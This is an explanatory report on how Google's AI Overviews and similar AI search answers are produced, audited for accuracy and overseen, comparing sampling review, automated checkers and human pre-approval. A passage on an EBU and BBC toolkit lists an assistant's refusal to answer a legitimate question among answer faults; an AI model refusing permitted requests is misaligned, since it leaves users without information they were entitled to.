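# Human Review of AI-Generated Search Answers: Its Limits, and How It Compares with Mixed Human and Automated Moderation

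## What counts as editorial oversight when a machine writes the answer?

An AI search answer is text that a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of writing to predict which words come next) produces in reply to a search query. The answer is usually based on web pages the search engine has just found, and it links to them. The most widely seen kind is Google's AI Overview, which appears near the top of the ordinary results page whether or not the user wanted it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a company figure of more than 2 billion users. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Gemini and AI Mode produce similar answers, but people have to go to those services and ask.

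Editorial oversight is human judgement over what a service publishes. Editors read articles before publication, set house rules, spot-check and print corrections. Search companies do a good deal of the latter three. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes testing before launch, content policies, a rating programme and user feedback, but does not mention a person approving individual Overviews.

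### From edited directories to generated answers

Human editors were once much more directly involved in web search. Yahoo began in 1994 as a list of sites that two Stanford students, Jerry Yang and David Filo, sorted by hand, and its staff continued to decide which sites to list and under what heading. The Open Directory Project, founded in 1998, used volunteers to do the same. The web grew far faster than editors could read it. Google, also founded in 1998, used software to rank pages, largely by the links between them, and that approach prevailed. Yahoo closed its directory in 2014, and the Open Directory closed in 2017.

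People still had a role in search, but they now helped evaluate the ranking system instead of judging individual sites as directory editors had. Google hired contract workers, called raters, to score search results against written guidelines. Engineers use the scores to judge whether a change to the ranking software has improved the results, but a rater's score does not move a page up or down.

Featured snippets, introduced in 2014, are passages that software lifts from a web page and puts in a box above the links. Software chose the passage, but a person had usually written it, and anyone could open the page and find it there. Google began rolling out AI Overviews to US users on 14 May 2024. TechTarget's *Google Search Generative Experience SGE* explains that an AI Overview combines several pages, while a snippet draws on one. After the rollout began, the text in the most prominent spot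 often had no human author.

### How the answer comes about

Suppose someone types "can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril", lisinopril being a common blood-pressure drug. (The query and everything that happens to it below are invented, and none of it is medical advice.)

The system first determines whether to show an answer. Google says it shows Overviews where they add something to ordinary results and where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". It tries to keep them off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and may withhold them on breaking news. It does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders have to infer them. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an Overview on 13.7% of them, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Overviews appeared on 26.6% of health searches and 7.5% of political ones. The rate depends heavily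 on the mix of queries. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 51.5% on a set of representative real-user queries. Suppose the ibuprofen question passes this check.

Next the model may rewrite the query or split it into several, which is called query fan-out. In Google's example for site owners, a search about a lawn full of weeds might become "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", among others. The ibuprofen question could become "ibuprofen lisinopril interaction" and "painkillers for people with high blood pressure". Errors can begin at this step. A rater quoted in *What Does It Take To Moderate AI Overviews?* (Bansal, 2025) said the model sometimes "asks questions that are entirely off topic".

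The system then retrieves pages for each of these queries. In the Google antitrust case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that Google uses a tool called FastSearch to supply its Gemini models with web results. FastSearch is quicker than ordinary search because it fetches fewer documents, but its results are of lower quality. For the ibuprofen question, it might return a hospital leaflet, a drug-reference page and a forum thread.

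The model writes from these sources: "An occasional dose of ibuprofen is usually fine with lisinopril, but regular use can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys." If the leaflet's reassurance about occasional doses covered only people with healthy kidneys, the model has dropped that condition. The sentence reads well, and most people who see it will come to no harm, but it misleads a reader with kidney disease.

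According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the models find further supporting pages while they are generating the response. The list of linked sources therefore develops along with the text, so nobody could approve the sources first and the wording afterwards.

Engineers call tying an answer to outside documents in this way "grounding", or retrieval-augmented generation. People who audit the answers use "grounding" to mean how well the cited pages support what the answer says. The second sense is the useful one for oversight, but an answer can be grounded in this sense and still be false. Grossman and colleagues caught an Overview naming Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet taken place. It cited several sources, and one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, did name him as the winner. The court's findings include testimony that generative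 products treat search results as fact, which is more or less what happened there.

### No fixed text to approve

Newspaper articles and the passages behind featured snippets exist before anyone reads them. If an editor approves a snippet's passage, that decision holds until somebody changes the page. But a machine generates an answer when someone asks, and the next person to ask may get a different one.

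How much the answers differ depends on what one measures. Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of searches in which the same query was repeated on a later day. In 95.92% of pairs, either both searches produced an Overview or neither did. Where both produced one, the wording was identical in 0.06% of pairs. Identical wording is a strict test, since one changed word counts as a difference, and with trending queries the news itself changes from one day to the next.

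Simultaneous searches remove the second problem. Grossman and colleagues sent the same query twice at the same moment and measured the overlap in sources on a scale where 1 means identical sets. AI Overviews scored 0.66 and ordinary results 0.78. Trivial edits, such as "what's" for "what is" or a missing question mark, cut the similarity of the Overviews' source lists by a further 29%. *Ask Again* (2026) put identical questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, roughly 50 times each and mostly within a few minutes, and no question got the same answer more than 19 times. Answers several minutes apart were no less alike than answers close together, which suggests that the variation came from chance inside the systems rather than from changes on the web.

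These changes matter because they sometimes alter the answer itself, not only its phrasing. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of generative search on the forum site Reddit, found that answers often stayed similar in language even when their sources changed. But *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) asked questions that allow only a yes, a no or a mixed reply, and between 11% and 17% of AI Overviews switched from one of these replies to another within five minutes. In one case, the answer to whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre changed from no to yes in that time. A language model sorted the replies, so some of the switches may be sorting errors, though the Soria one clearly is not.

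A reviewer could therefore approve an answer to the ibuprofen question that mentions the kidney condition and still learn rather little about the answer the next patient sees. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* calls a generative response "one draw from a distribution". A search company would need to approve the whole distribution, but a person can only read individual answers drawn from it.

An accurate featured snippet does not guarantee that the AI Overview on the same page is accurate. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 322 searches about baby care and pregnancy where both appeared. The two directly contradicted each other in 1.8% of cases, and their numbers did not match in 18.7%.

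A company could restore a fixed text by generating an answer once, storing it and serving it to everyone who types the same words. Xu and colleagues suspect that some responses to trending queries already come from such a store. This would help with popular questions but not with a query that one person types once, and rare queries have caused some of the most embarrassing failures. In May 2024, an Overview gave advice on how many rocks to eat. Google said in *AI Overviews*, a blog post about that month's errors, that practically no one had asked the question before.

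### Where people can act

The earliest opportunity for oversight is *writing policy*, which means setting the rules on what answers may contain and what sources they may use. Google holds sources to a higher standard on what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, such as health, and for many of these queries the Overview tells users to consult an expert. A rule like that could put "ask your pharmacist" under the ibuprofen answer, but it cannot reveal that this particular answer has lost a condition, because a policy affects an answer only through the software that applies it.

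*Excluding topics* is cruder but, where it works, more effective, since an answer that never appears cannot mislead. In 2024 Google responded to the rocks episode partly by adding restrictions on when Overviews appear. Exclusion also removes good answers, and it depends on software recognising the topic. Grossman and colleagues saw Overviews on only 8.1% of trending queries, but one of those Overviews contained the boxing mistake. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test, in June 2026, of a switch that lets website owners keep their sites out of generative answers. This may not improve the answers, because if a hospital opts out, the model can still draw on a forum thread.

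In *sampling review*, people check a small selection of answers to estimate quality. One rater who works on AI Overviews told Bansal that a queue assigns cases to raters at random. Such work might reveal that answers about drug interactions often omit the conditions under which they hold. Engineers could then change the system, but too late to protect people who had already asked. Sampling is also poor at finding rare faults. If an error occurs once in 10,000 answers, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it about nine times out of ten. Google reported in 2024 that it had found content-policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million of the unique queries that produced an Overview, which is too rare for sampling to find.

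*Review before publication* means that a person approves the text before any user sees it. Only this form of human oversight could catch the missing kidney condition in time, and only if the reviewer opens the leaflet and knows enough to see why the condition matters. Reviewers can also approve fluent machine text that they should have questioned, a tendency known as automation bias. The text also can't change after approval, so either the user waits for the review or the service serves stored answers.

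That leaves *correction after a complaint*. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* tells users to press a thumbs-down button, choose a category of problem and submit a report, which includes the query and its results. A newspaper corrects an article by replacing the faulty text, but a faulty AI Overview may never appear again anyway, and Google can instead change the conditions that produced it. The company said in 2024 that it does not "fix" queries one by one but looks for updates that improve many at once, although it does remove answers that break its policies. Complaints also depend on somebody noticing the error, and the ibuprofen reader cannot tell that the answer omits a condition.

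### Recall, precision and hybrid moderation

A service can also put an automated checker between the model and the user. The checker is a classifier or a second language model that judges the first model's output. Recall and precision measure how well it performs. Recall is the share of bad items that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are bad.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 50 contain a false statement. In 30 of these, the cited pages do not support the statement; in the other 20, the answer repeats a page that is wrong. A checker that compares answers with their sources flags 40 answers, 24 of which contain a false statement. Its precision is 60% (24 of 40) and its recall is 48% (24 of 50). Even a perfect checker of this type would catch only 30 of the 50, because the other 20 match their sources.

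High precision can also hide middling recall. Xu and colleagues used a language model to break Overviews into single factual claims and tested it against human readers. Its precision was 98.26%, so almost every claim it extracted was sound, but its recall was 83.23%, so it missed about one in six.

If people read the 40 flagged answers and the machine decides the other 960, the service is using hybrid moderation, in which machines decide most cases and people handle selected cases, appeals and quality checks. Social platforms use a version of it. Passing a case from the machine to a person is called escalation, and it usually follows a rule or a confidence threshold. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they stop 24 false answers by reading 40, and the other 26 reach users. If the service lowered the threshold, the checker might flag 150 answers and catch 29 of the 30 ungrounded errors. Reviewers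 would then read nearly four times as many answers to stop five more false ones, and the 20 answers that repeat a wrong page would still reach users unless the checker happened to flag them by mistake.

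## How often are AI search answers wrong?

Published error rates for AI search answers range from under 10% to over 60%, and one study found rates at both ends of that range. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test of 1,609 AI Overviews by Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. In that test, 9% of the Overviews got the question wrong, but 61% failed a stricter test that also required the cited pages to support everything else the Overview said. Error rates vary between audits largely because auditors count different things as faults, and partly because they run different searches.

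### Checking claims against the cited pages

Every day for 40 days, Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States under 19 topics. They typed each one into a browser with no search history. Of the 55,393 searches, 7,583 produced an AI Overview.

How often Overviews appeared varied widely by topic, from 46.1% of searches about hobbies and leisure and 39.9% about science to 9.6% about law and government and 3.5% about beauty and fashion. Among questions, they appeared for 84.3% of searches beginning with "how" but only 39.8% of those beginning with "did". Longer searches drew more Overviews than short ones, even when they weren't questions. The overall rate jumped to 32.1% on the day NASA launched the Artemis II Moon mission. That seems to conflict with Google's statement that it may withhold Overviews on breaking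 news, though a day full of science searches would raise the rate anyway. Across the 19 topics, the team found no significant relation between how often Overviews appeared and how well their sources supported them, so a low rate doesn't indicate careful answers.

The researchers measured that support with a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning. It split each Overview into single factual claims, about 13 on average, and compared each claim with the full text of the pages the Overview cited. It gave each of 98,020 claims one of five verdicts.

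| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars end at about 10:30 p.m.; the page with that time was about 2025 |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024; another cited page gives 2023 |
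| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon; the pages describe a loop around it, without entering orbit |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS; no cited page mentions AXS |

The last three verdicts make up the 11.0% of claims that the team counts as unsupported. Most of these are omissions, and an omitted claim may well be true. For example, Coachella may sell tickets on AXS, but the reader can't confirm it from the links. Only 41.9% of Overviews had no unsupported claims, and in 2.7% more than half the claims were unsupported.

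Two annotators independently relabelled 100 of the checker's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and ended up agreeing with 98. They agreed with all 60 verdicts of ambiguous, incorrect or omitted, so when the checker reports a fault, the fault is probably there in the text it read. Both disagreements were over claims the checker had rated too favourably. The evidence on claims that passed is weaker, because the annotators looked at only 40 of 87,204. If one in twenty of the claims that passed lacked support, the total would be over 15% instead of 11%. This is close to a worst case, since an error can be as mild as calling a vague match clear.

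Other weaknesses inflate the 11%. The team did not collect text from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which Overviews cite fairly often. About 60% of the claims marked incorrect or omitted came from Overviews with at least one link to such a site. If the unread pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would drop to 5.3%. The team also often fetched weather forecast pages hours or days after the Overview appeared, when the numbers had changed. This is largely why only 48.2% of claims in the climate category, which was mostly weather forecasts, had support.

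In its September 2026 summary of the work, WashU repeats the researchers' advice to treat 11% as an upper limit. That seems reasonable for unsupported claims, though the lenient verdicts and the facts that the software never extracted are reasons the figure could be too low. It is not an upper limit on false statements, since a supported claim can still be false.

Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%. Google may well apply stricter grounding there, but the figure comes from only 74 Overviews, and more than half the searches in the sample were about sport. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely independent of how well the claims were supported, so sending the model to more credible sites would probably not fix unsupported claims by itself.

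### Checking answers against a known answer

Oumi tested whether answers were true, at the request of The New York Times. It ran Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI that each have one accepted answer. The analysis covered 4,326 searches, according to The Indian Express, which carried the Times article. AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model handled the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

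OpenAI's GPT-5 marked an Overview correct if its answer to the question matched the accepted answer, so an Overview that gave the right date but got background facts wrong would still count as correct. A separate model, Oumi's own HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages supported each statement.

Some of the wrong answers cited pages that contained the correct answer. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an Overview that stated there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it cited the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him as a member. Another Overview gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum. Its sources were a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page, which contained conflicting information about the museum.

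The Overviews were accurate much more often than their sources fully supported them. In the February round, 57% of the correct Overviews contained at least one statement that the cited passages did not back up. The Decoder reports that this share had risen from 37% to 56% between the two models. Webb gives the same percentages, but as shares of all answers to the 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds. On Webb's figures, the shares among correct answers were roughly 42% and 60%. Either way, the rise is around 30 answers out of 158, which is hard to put down to chance. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 89% to 94%, or about eight answers. That could be chance, although the larger samples also point to an improvement. The 158 questions may be unusual in other ways, because Oumi kept only Overviews whose links all pointed to particular passages that it could find.

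Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because its benchmark contained mistakes and did not resemble what people search for, and because Oumi had used one AI system to grade another.

The complaint about mistakes has some weight, because a wrong entry in the answer key will usually make a correct Overview look wrong. Google prefers its own cleaned-up version, with fact-checked answers to about a quarter of the original questions. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three points. Three points would be a third of the reported 9% error rate, so most of the errors would remain. But those scores are for the models, not Overviews, so a better test would be to score Overviews on only the questions that the two sets share.

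Google's objection to the choice of questions is stronger. Ortiz explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that OpenAI's trainers had to write questions with a single undisputed answer that would not change over time. GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two older OpenAI models, also had to get each question wrong, which selected for difficult questions. Maarten Sap, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point was "somewhat valid". However, OpenAI designed the benchmark for models without internet access, and a question that a model gets wrong from memory may be easy for one that can look up the answer. The 9% is therefore not an error rate for ordinary searches, and the real rate could be higher or lower. The Times's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour has the same problem because it is based on the 9%.

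How much it matters that one AI graded another depends on the result. Comparing an Overview with a known answer is fairly easy, so GPT-5's grading mistakes probably don't change the accuracy figure much.

Judging whether a source supports an answer is harder. Oumi checked HallOumi's verdicts by hand on only 25 correct Overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. HallOumi also received only the passage each link pointed to and the page's title and address. Webb concedes that Google's model may have processed more than that. Some statements marked "unsupported" could therefore have had support further down the same page.

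Neither Oumi nor Google has shown how Overviews compare with what people would otherwise have read. The Decoder points out that ordinary search results also contain errors, and that a person clicking through them might have ended up better or worse informed.

### Answers read by people

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* used human coders for almost all its judgements, partly because earlier research had found that people and language models agreed only moderately on this kind of task. In April 2025, the researchers searched Google for 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy, drawn or adapted from real Bing searches. AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the questions.

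Coders found that the Overview and the featured snippet were inconsistent in 32.3% of the cases where both appeared. Direct contradictions and clashing numbers made up about 20 percentage points of that. In the other 11.8% of cases, the answers differed in subtler ways, such as how serious they made a risk sound or whether the advice depended on the baby's age or allergy history. For readers who looked only at the text Google highlights, the inconsistency rate was 40.7%. The three coders agreed with one another reasonably well, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

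These findings don't give an error rate. If one answer says a food is safe in pregnancy and the other says it is not, one of them is wrong, but the coders did not determine which. Two different age ranges for the same milestone might both come from respectable sources, and an Overview and a snippet that agree can both be wrong.

The coders also found that only 11% of Overviews advised consulting a health professional. That is lower than one might expect, since Google says its Overviews give such advice for many health queries. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody has established which questions need it, and a question about when babies start to smile presumably doesn't.

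The study's most useful finding for oversight may be an accidental one. The code of some results pages contained 157 Overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. Only 31% of the hidden Overviews agreed with the featured snippet, compared with 67% of the visible ones, and 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1%. Many of the hidden Overviews contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google's filtering therefore seemed to hold back worse answers than it let through, at least on these topics.

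The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the largest study in which people judged the answers. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and 22 news organisations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. Professional journalists evaluated more than 3,000 responses, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. The study tested chatbots and not AI Overviews, although Google uses Gemini models for both its chatbot and AI Overviews.

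Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions) in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. These shares add up to 51%, so at least 6% of answers had both kinds of problem. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its responses, but the EBU (2025) attributes this largely to poor sourcing, so the figure doesn't mean that Gemini got three-quarters of the news wrong.

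A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists many possible faults, including invented links, credit given to the wrong outlet, an over-confident tone and refusal to answer a legitimate question. Editors have good reason to care about all of these, but only some make an answer false. The judges also worked for organisations with a stake in the result. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures when it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies, as reported in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Judges without that stake might have defined a "significant" issue differently.

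It is also hard to say how fast the assistants are improving. The EBU and BBC report some progress since an earlier BBC study, but warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the newer study covers many publishers and the earlier one covered only one.

### Why the figures do not fit on one scale

Two measurements of the same fault can differ widely. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims were unsupported by the cited pages, while Oumi found 33%. But Xu and colleagues checked claims against whole pages, and Oumi used only the linked passages. Oumi also counted about three claims per Overview, where Xu and colleagues counted 13. One unsupported detail could therefore make a whole long sentence count as unsupported in Oumi's study, but only one of its several claims in the other. When whole Overviews are counted instead, the results are nearly the same: 58% of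 those in Xu and colleagues' sample contained at least one unsupported claim, compared with 57% of the correct Overviews in Oumi's. This similarity is partly coincidence, because the searches were so different, but it shows how much the choice of unit can affect the result.

Oumi's data suggest that unsupported claims and wrong answers overlap only loosely. The cited passages supported about two-thirds of the claims in Overviews that answered the question correctly, and about half in those that answered it incorrectly. A reader who clicked a link and found that it supported a claim would therefore have only weak evidence that the main answer was right.

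The studies treat outdated answers differently. The broadcasters counted outdated information as an accuracy problem. SimpleQA leaves out questions whose answers change, so it hardly tests for outdated answers. Xu and colleagues' checker could mark a weather forecast as wrong when it had been right at the time but the web page had since changed.

Misleading answers are the hardest to count. The invented Overview about ibuprofen and lisinopril, which left out a condition about healthy kidneys, would probably pass most of these tests. A checker looking for support would find some, because the hospital leaflet does say that an occasional dose is fine. SimpleQA's questions each have one undisputed answer, which leaves little room for answers that depend on conditions. The baby-care coders would have noticed a missing condition only if the featured snippet on the same page had included it. A pharmacist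 comparing the answer with the leaflet would be much more likely to notice the omission, but none of these studies had pharmacists check answers to drug questions.

The studies also used different kinds of searches. Trending queries lean heavily towards sport, and benchmark questions towards obscure facts. The baby-care set consists entirely of well-formed questions, which is probably a large part of why Overviews appeared on 84% of them but on only 26.6% of the health searches Xu and colleagues studied. The systems have changed too. Even the Washington University audit, which the university publicised in September 2026, used searches from March and April, before Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May.

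Measuring the error rate in ordinary use would require a random sample of Google searches and someone qualified to judge each answer. Google has the query logs to draw such a sample, but David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that the company had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data.

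## Could people check every answer before it is shown?

Google would need tens of millions of people working every day to approve each AI Overview before it appeared. Outsiders can only estimate how many Overviews Google shows, and their estimates differ by a factor of almost four, but even the lowest is far more than any workforce could read.

### How many answers there are

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to its internal data from January 2025, cited by Srinivasan (2025) in *AI, personalization and the future of shopping*. The last total it had given was "more than 2 trillion" in 2016, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*. The same article mentions an outside estimate of 5.9 trillion, which may be a little high because it is based on a panel of users in wealthier countries.

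Google's figure of 5 trillion queries a year, or nearly 14 billion a day, is probably too low by now. Google was still using it in March 2026, when the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune (2026) reported on the company's advertising business. But Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told investors that autumn that queries were growing faster than at any time in the past five years (Search Engine Journal, *Google's Q3 Earnings Call Casts Shadow Over Classic Search*).

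The share of searches that produce an Overview is much less certain. Xu and colleagues got one on 13.7% of trending searches. Grossman and colleagues got one on 51.5% of 5,000 real user queries from ORCAS, a public collection of searches. They also tested 6,500 queries of other kinds, and the rate across all 11,500 was 65.6%. It ranged from 17.4% for product keywords typed into Amazon to 94.6% for questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

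Both studies counted each query once, however many people type it. The most common searches are probably the names of websites, and Grossman and colleagues found Overviews less often on searches for a particular site than on searches for information. The share of all searches with an Overview could therefore be well below 51.5%. Both teams also searched from the United States, and Overviews aren't available everywhere. France still didn't have them in April 2026, according to Clubic's *ChatGPT et les autres chatbots IA devaient tuer Google*. But neither rate includes answers in AI Mode, Google's separate chat-style search.

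### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose that a check takes 10 minutes and that Google has 1,500 raters to do the checking. (Both numbers come from accounts of its existing rating work, which the next section discusses.) A reviewer working an eight-hour shift without a break could make 48 checks. At the lower activation rate, 5 trillion searches a year produce about 1.9 billion Overviews a day, so checking every one would take 39 million reviewers, compared with the 1,500 assumed here.

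| | Overviews on 13.7% of searches | Overviews on 51.5% of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a day | 1.9 billion | 7.1 billion |
| Reviewers at work each day | 39 million | 147 million |
| Share of answers that 1,500 raters could check | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 98,000 |

With two days off a week, the payroll would have to be about 55 million or 206 million people.

Checking every answer would take millions of reviewers a day even under more favorable assumptions. If a check took one minute, the lower estimate would still be 3.9 million. If Overviews appeared on only 1% of searches and each check took 10 minutes, the number would be 2.9 million. If 1,500 raters had to check 1.9 billion answers in one shift, they could spend about a fortieth of a second on each.

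Checking every answer would also be unaffordable. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, a 10-minute check costs $2.50. Even at the lower activation rate, checking all 1.9 billion answers would cost about $4.7 billion a day. Search Engine Journal reports Google's search revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $63 billion, or about $685 million a day, so the reviewers would cost nearly seven times that revenue.

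### When many people ask the same thing

These totals count a separate check for every search. But many people type the same words, so if Google stored an approved answer, one check could serve all of them. If 100,000 people asked the same question, one 10-minute check would replace more than 2,000 shifts of work.

How much this would save overall depends on how often queries repeat. Google says that 15% of each day's searches have never been made before. Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022) reports that the share was 25% in 2007 and has been 15% since 2013.

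Even if every query that anyone has ever typed already had an approved answer that never went out of date, about 2 billion searches a day would still be new. At the two activation rates, they would produce roughly 280 million or 1.1 billion answers, which would require 5.9 million or 22 million reviewers. The real numbers would probably be higher, because new queries are presumably longer than familiar ones, and both audits found that longer queries trigger Overviews more often.

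Storing checked answers wouldn't save work on all of the other 85% of queries either. A query counts as a repeat even if only one person has typed it before, ten years ago, and a stored answer saves work only if somebody asks again while it is still good. Google's 15% figure doesn't show how many of the remaining queries are common enough to be worth checking.

A company can keep as many approved answers current as it can check in a day, multiplied by the number of days an approval lasts. Google's 1,500 raters could do 72,000 checks a day, which would keep about 500,000 answers current if each approval lasted a week, or 2.2 million if it lasted a month. A couple of million well-chosen answers might cover a fair share of the questions people ask. An answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril could plausibly last a month, but an answer about last night's match is out of date once the next match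 is played.

Google would also have to show the approved text unchanged, whereas it now adapts its AI responses to the user's location and account. *Google Search*, a safety assessment that the American children's charity Common Sense Media ran between May and July 2026, mentions responses that named nearby hospitals. An answer that names a hospital in San Francisco is of little use in Chicago, so a stored answer would have to omit such details or let software add them after approval.

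An Overview's sources also vary by device. In tests by Grossman and colleagues, the similarity of the sources, taking their order into account, was 0.69 between two searches on the same kind of device but 0.53 between a phone and a desktop computer. Moving the search from New Jersey to Texas made almost no difference. When small edits to a query changed the sources more, the text of the Overview also tended to change more (a correlation of 0.62). A reviewer who approved the phone version might therefore have missed much of what desktop users see.

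Google could make each approval cover more searches by using one answer for every query that means the same thing. That would work well for queries that differ only in "what is" and "what's". But "can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril" and "can I take ibuprofen with lisinopril and kidney disease" share most of their words and need different answers. Software would have to tell them apart, and when it failed, a reader would get an answer that a person had approved for a different question. If the page labels that answer as checked, it seems worse in one respect than an unchecked answer, because the label gives the reader false assurance.

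The way people search may also be making stored answers less useful. Queries in AI Mode are three times as long as traditional ones, and a "significant portion" lead to follow-up questions, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Hits $63B, Details AI Mode Ad Tests*. A follow-up such as "what if I only take one?" can't be answered without the conversation before it. Google Lens, which searches from a picture, handles more than 25 billion searches a month, the Daily Tribune reports. Two people's photographs of the same kind of rash are different queries.

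### The wait for a checked answer

Users don't have to wait for review if the answer was approved and stored before they asked. For any other answer, they have to wait the 10 minutes that review takes.

Google CEO Sundar Pichai said in April 2026 that the company had cut search latency, the delay before results arrive, by more than 35% over five years while adding AI features to the page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Revenue Hits 19% Growth*. Ten minutes of review would add far more delay than Google removed.

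Ten minutes is the shortest possible wait, because it assumes that a reviewer is free the moment the model finishes writing. At the lower activation rate, Google produces nearly 22,000 Overviews a second. If a reviewer spends 600 seconds on each, 13 million people have to be reading at once, or 39 million a day across three shifts. Searches don't arrive evenly, so answers would queue during a big news event unless the company kept millions of extra reviewers who were idle the rest of the time.

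Google could show the ordinary links immediately and add the AI Overview once a person had approved it. Someone with a question about taking ibuprofen for a headache might wait, but most people would presumably have clicked on a link or given up before it appeared. Live scores would be out of date by the time they were approved.

### Tens of millions of wrong answers an hour?

The same search volumes can be used to test a widely repeated claim about how many wrong answers Google gives. Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, puts the number at more than 57 million an hour, or nearly a million a minute. That figure combines five trillion searches a year, or 571 million an hour, with the result of Oumi's test, which found that roughly one Overview in ten was wrong.

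But a tenth of all searches is correct only if every search produces an Overview. The table below adjusts for this and uses both the rounded 10% and Oumi's unrounded 9%.

| Searches with an Overview | Overviews an hour | Wrong if 10% are wrong | Wrong if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 571 million | 57 million | 51 million |
| 51.5% | 294 million | 29 million | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 78 million | 7.8 million | 7.0 million |

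At the higher activation rate, the number is about half the published figure, so "tens of millions" is still correct. At the lower rate, the number is 7 or 8 million.

All of these figures still depend on the assumption that a benchmark's error rate holds for ordinary searches in every country and language. Oumi's test also gave each question equal weight, but an hourly total should give more weight to popular questions, because one wrong answer to a very popular question can reach more people than thousands of wrong answers to rare ones. The hourly figure is too high if Google does better on popular questions, which seems likely, though Oumi didn't test it.

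Users also will not read and believe every Overview that appears on the page. Some will scroll past, and others will notice when the answer is wrong. Sims writes only that users "could be exposed to" the errors.

The figures also leave out AI Mode and any growth in searches since January 2025, both of which would raise the total. Even if the true error rate were 3%, a third of what Oumi found, Google would still show more than 2 million wrong Overviews an hour at the lower activation rate.

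### What a sample can measure

People can estimate how often answers are wrong without checking every one. For a random sample of *n* answers with an error rate of *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 1,500 raters checked 72,000 answers in a day and found 9% of them wrong, the margin would be 0.2 percentage points, giving a range of about 8.8% to 9.2%.

The formula doesn't include the number of answers Google serves, so 72,000 checks are just as informative about 7.1 billion answers as about 1.9 billion, as long as the sample is a tiny part of the total. With that many checks each day, a company could also detect a change of about 0.3 points from one day to the next, which would be useful after a model update.

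The precision falls quickly for narrower topics. Suppose one Overview in 1,000 is about drug interactions. A day's sample would contain about 72 of them, and an estimated error rate of 9% would have a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points either way. A month of sampling would reduce the margin to 1.2 points, if the system didn't change during that time.

The formula also accounts only for random sampling error. If raters miss one wrong answer in five, a true error rate of 9% will be measured as 7.2%, and a larger sample will only make the company more confident in the wrong number. Having two people check each answer would help reveal such mistakes, but would halve the sample and widen the margin of error to 0.3 percentage points.

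### What a sample misses

Suppose a particular fault occurs once in every million answers. A sample of 72,000 answers a day will include it about once every two weeks. For each time a rater sees the fault, it reaches about 26,000 users at the lower activation rate (about 1,900 a day) and about 98,000 at the higher rate (about 7,100 a day).

These ratios are the number of answers served divided by the number checked, so they are the same for common and rare faults. But the rarer the fault, the longer the company waits for its first example. Two weeks is the average wait, and there is a more than one in three chance that no example turns up in that time. The company would have to sample for about six weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. By then, about 78,000 people would have received the faulty answer at the lower volume.

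One example may not be enough, either. If 9% of answers are wrong, raters will find around 6,500 wrong answers a day, or some 90,000 over two weeks. Nobody has much reason to pick out the one that matters unless it is obviously dangerous.

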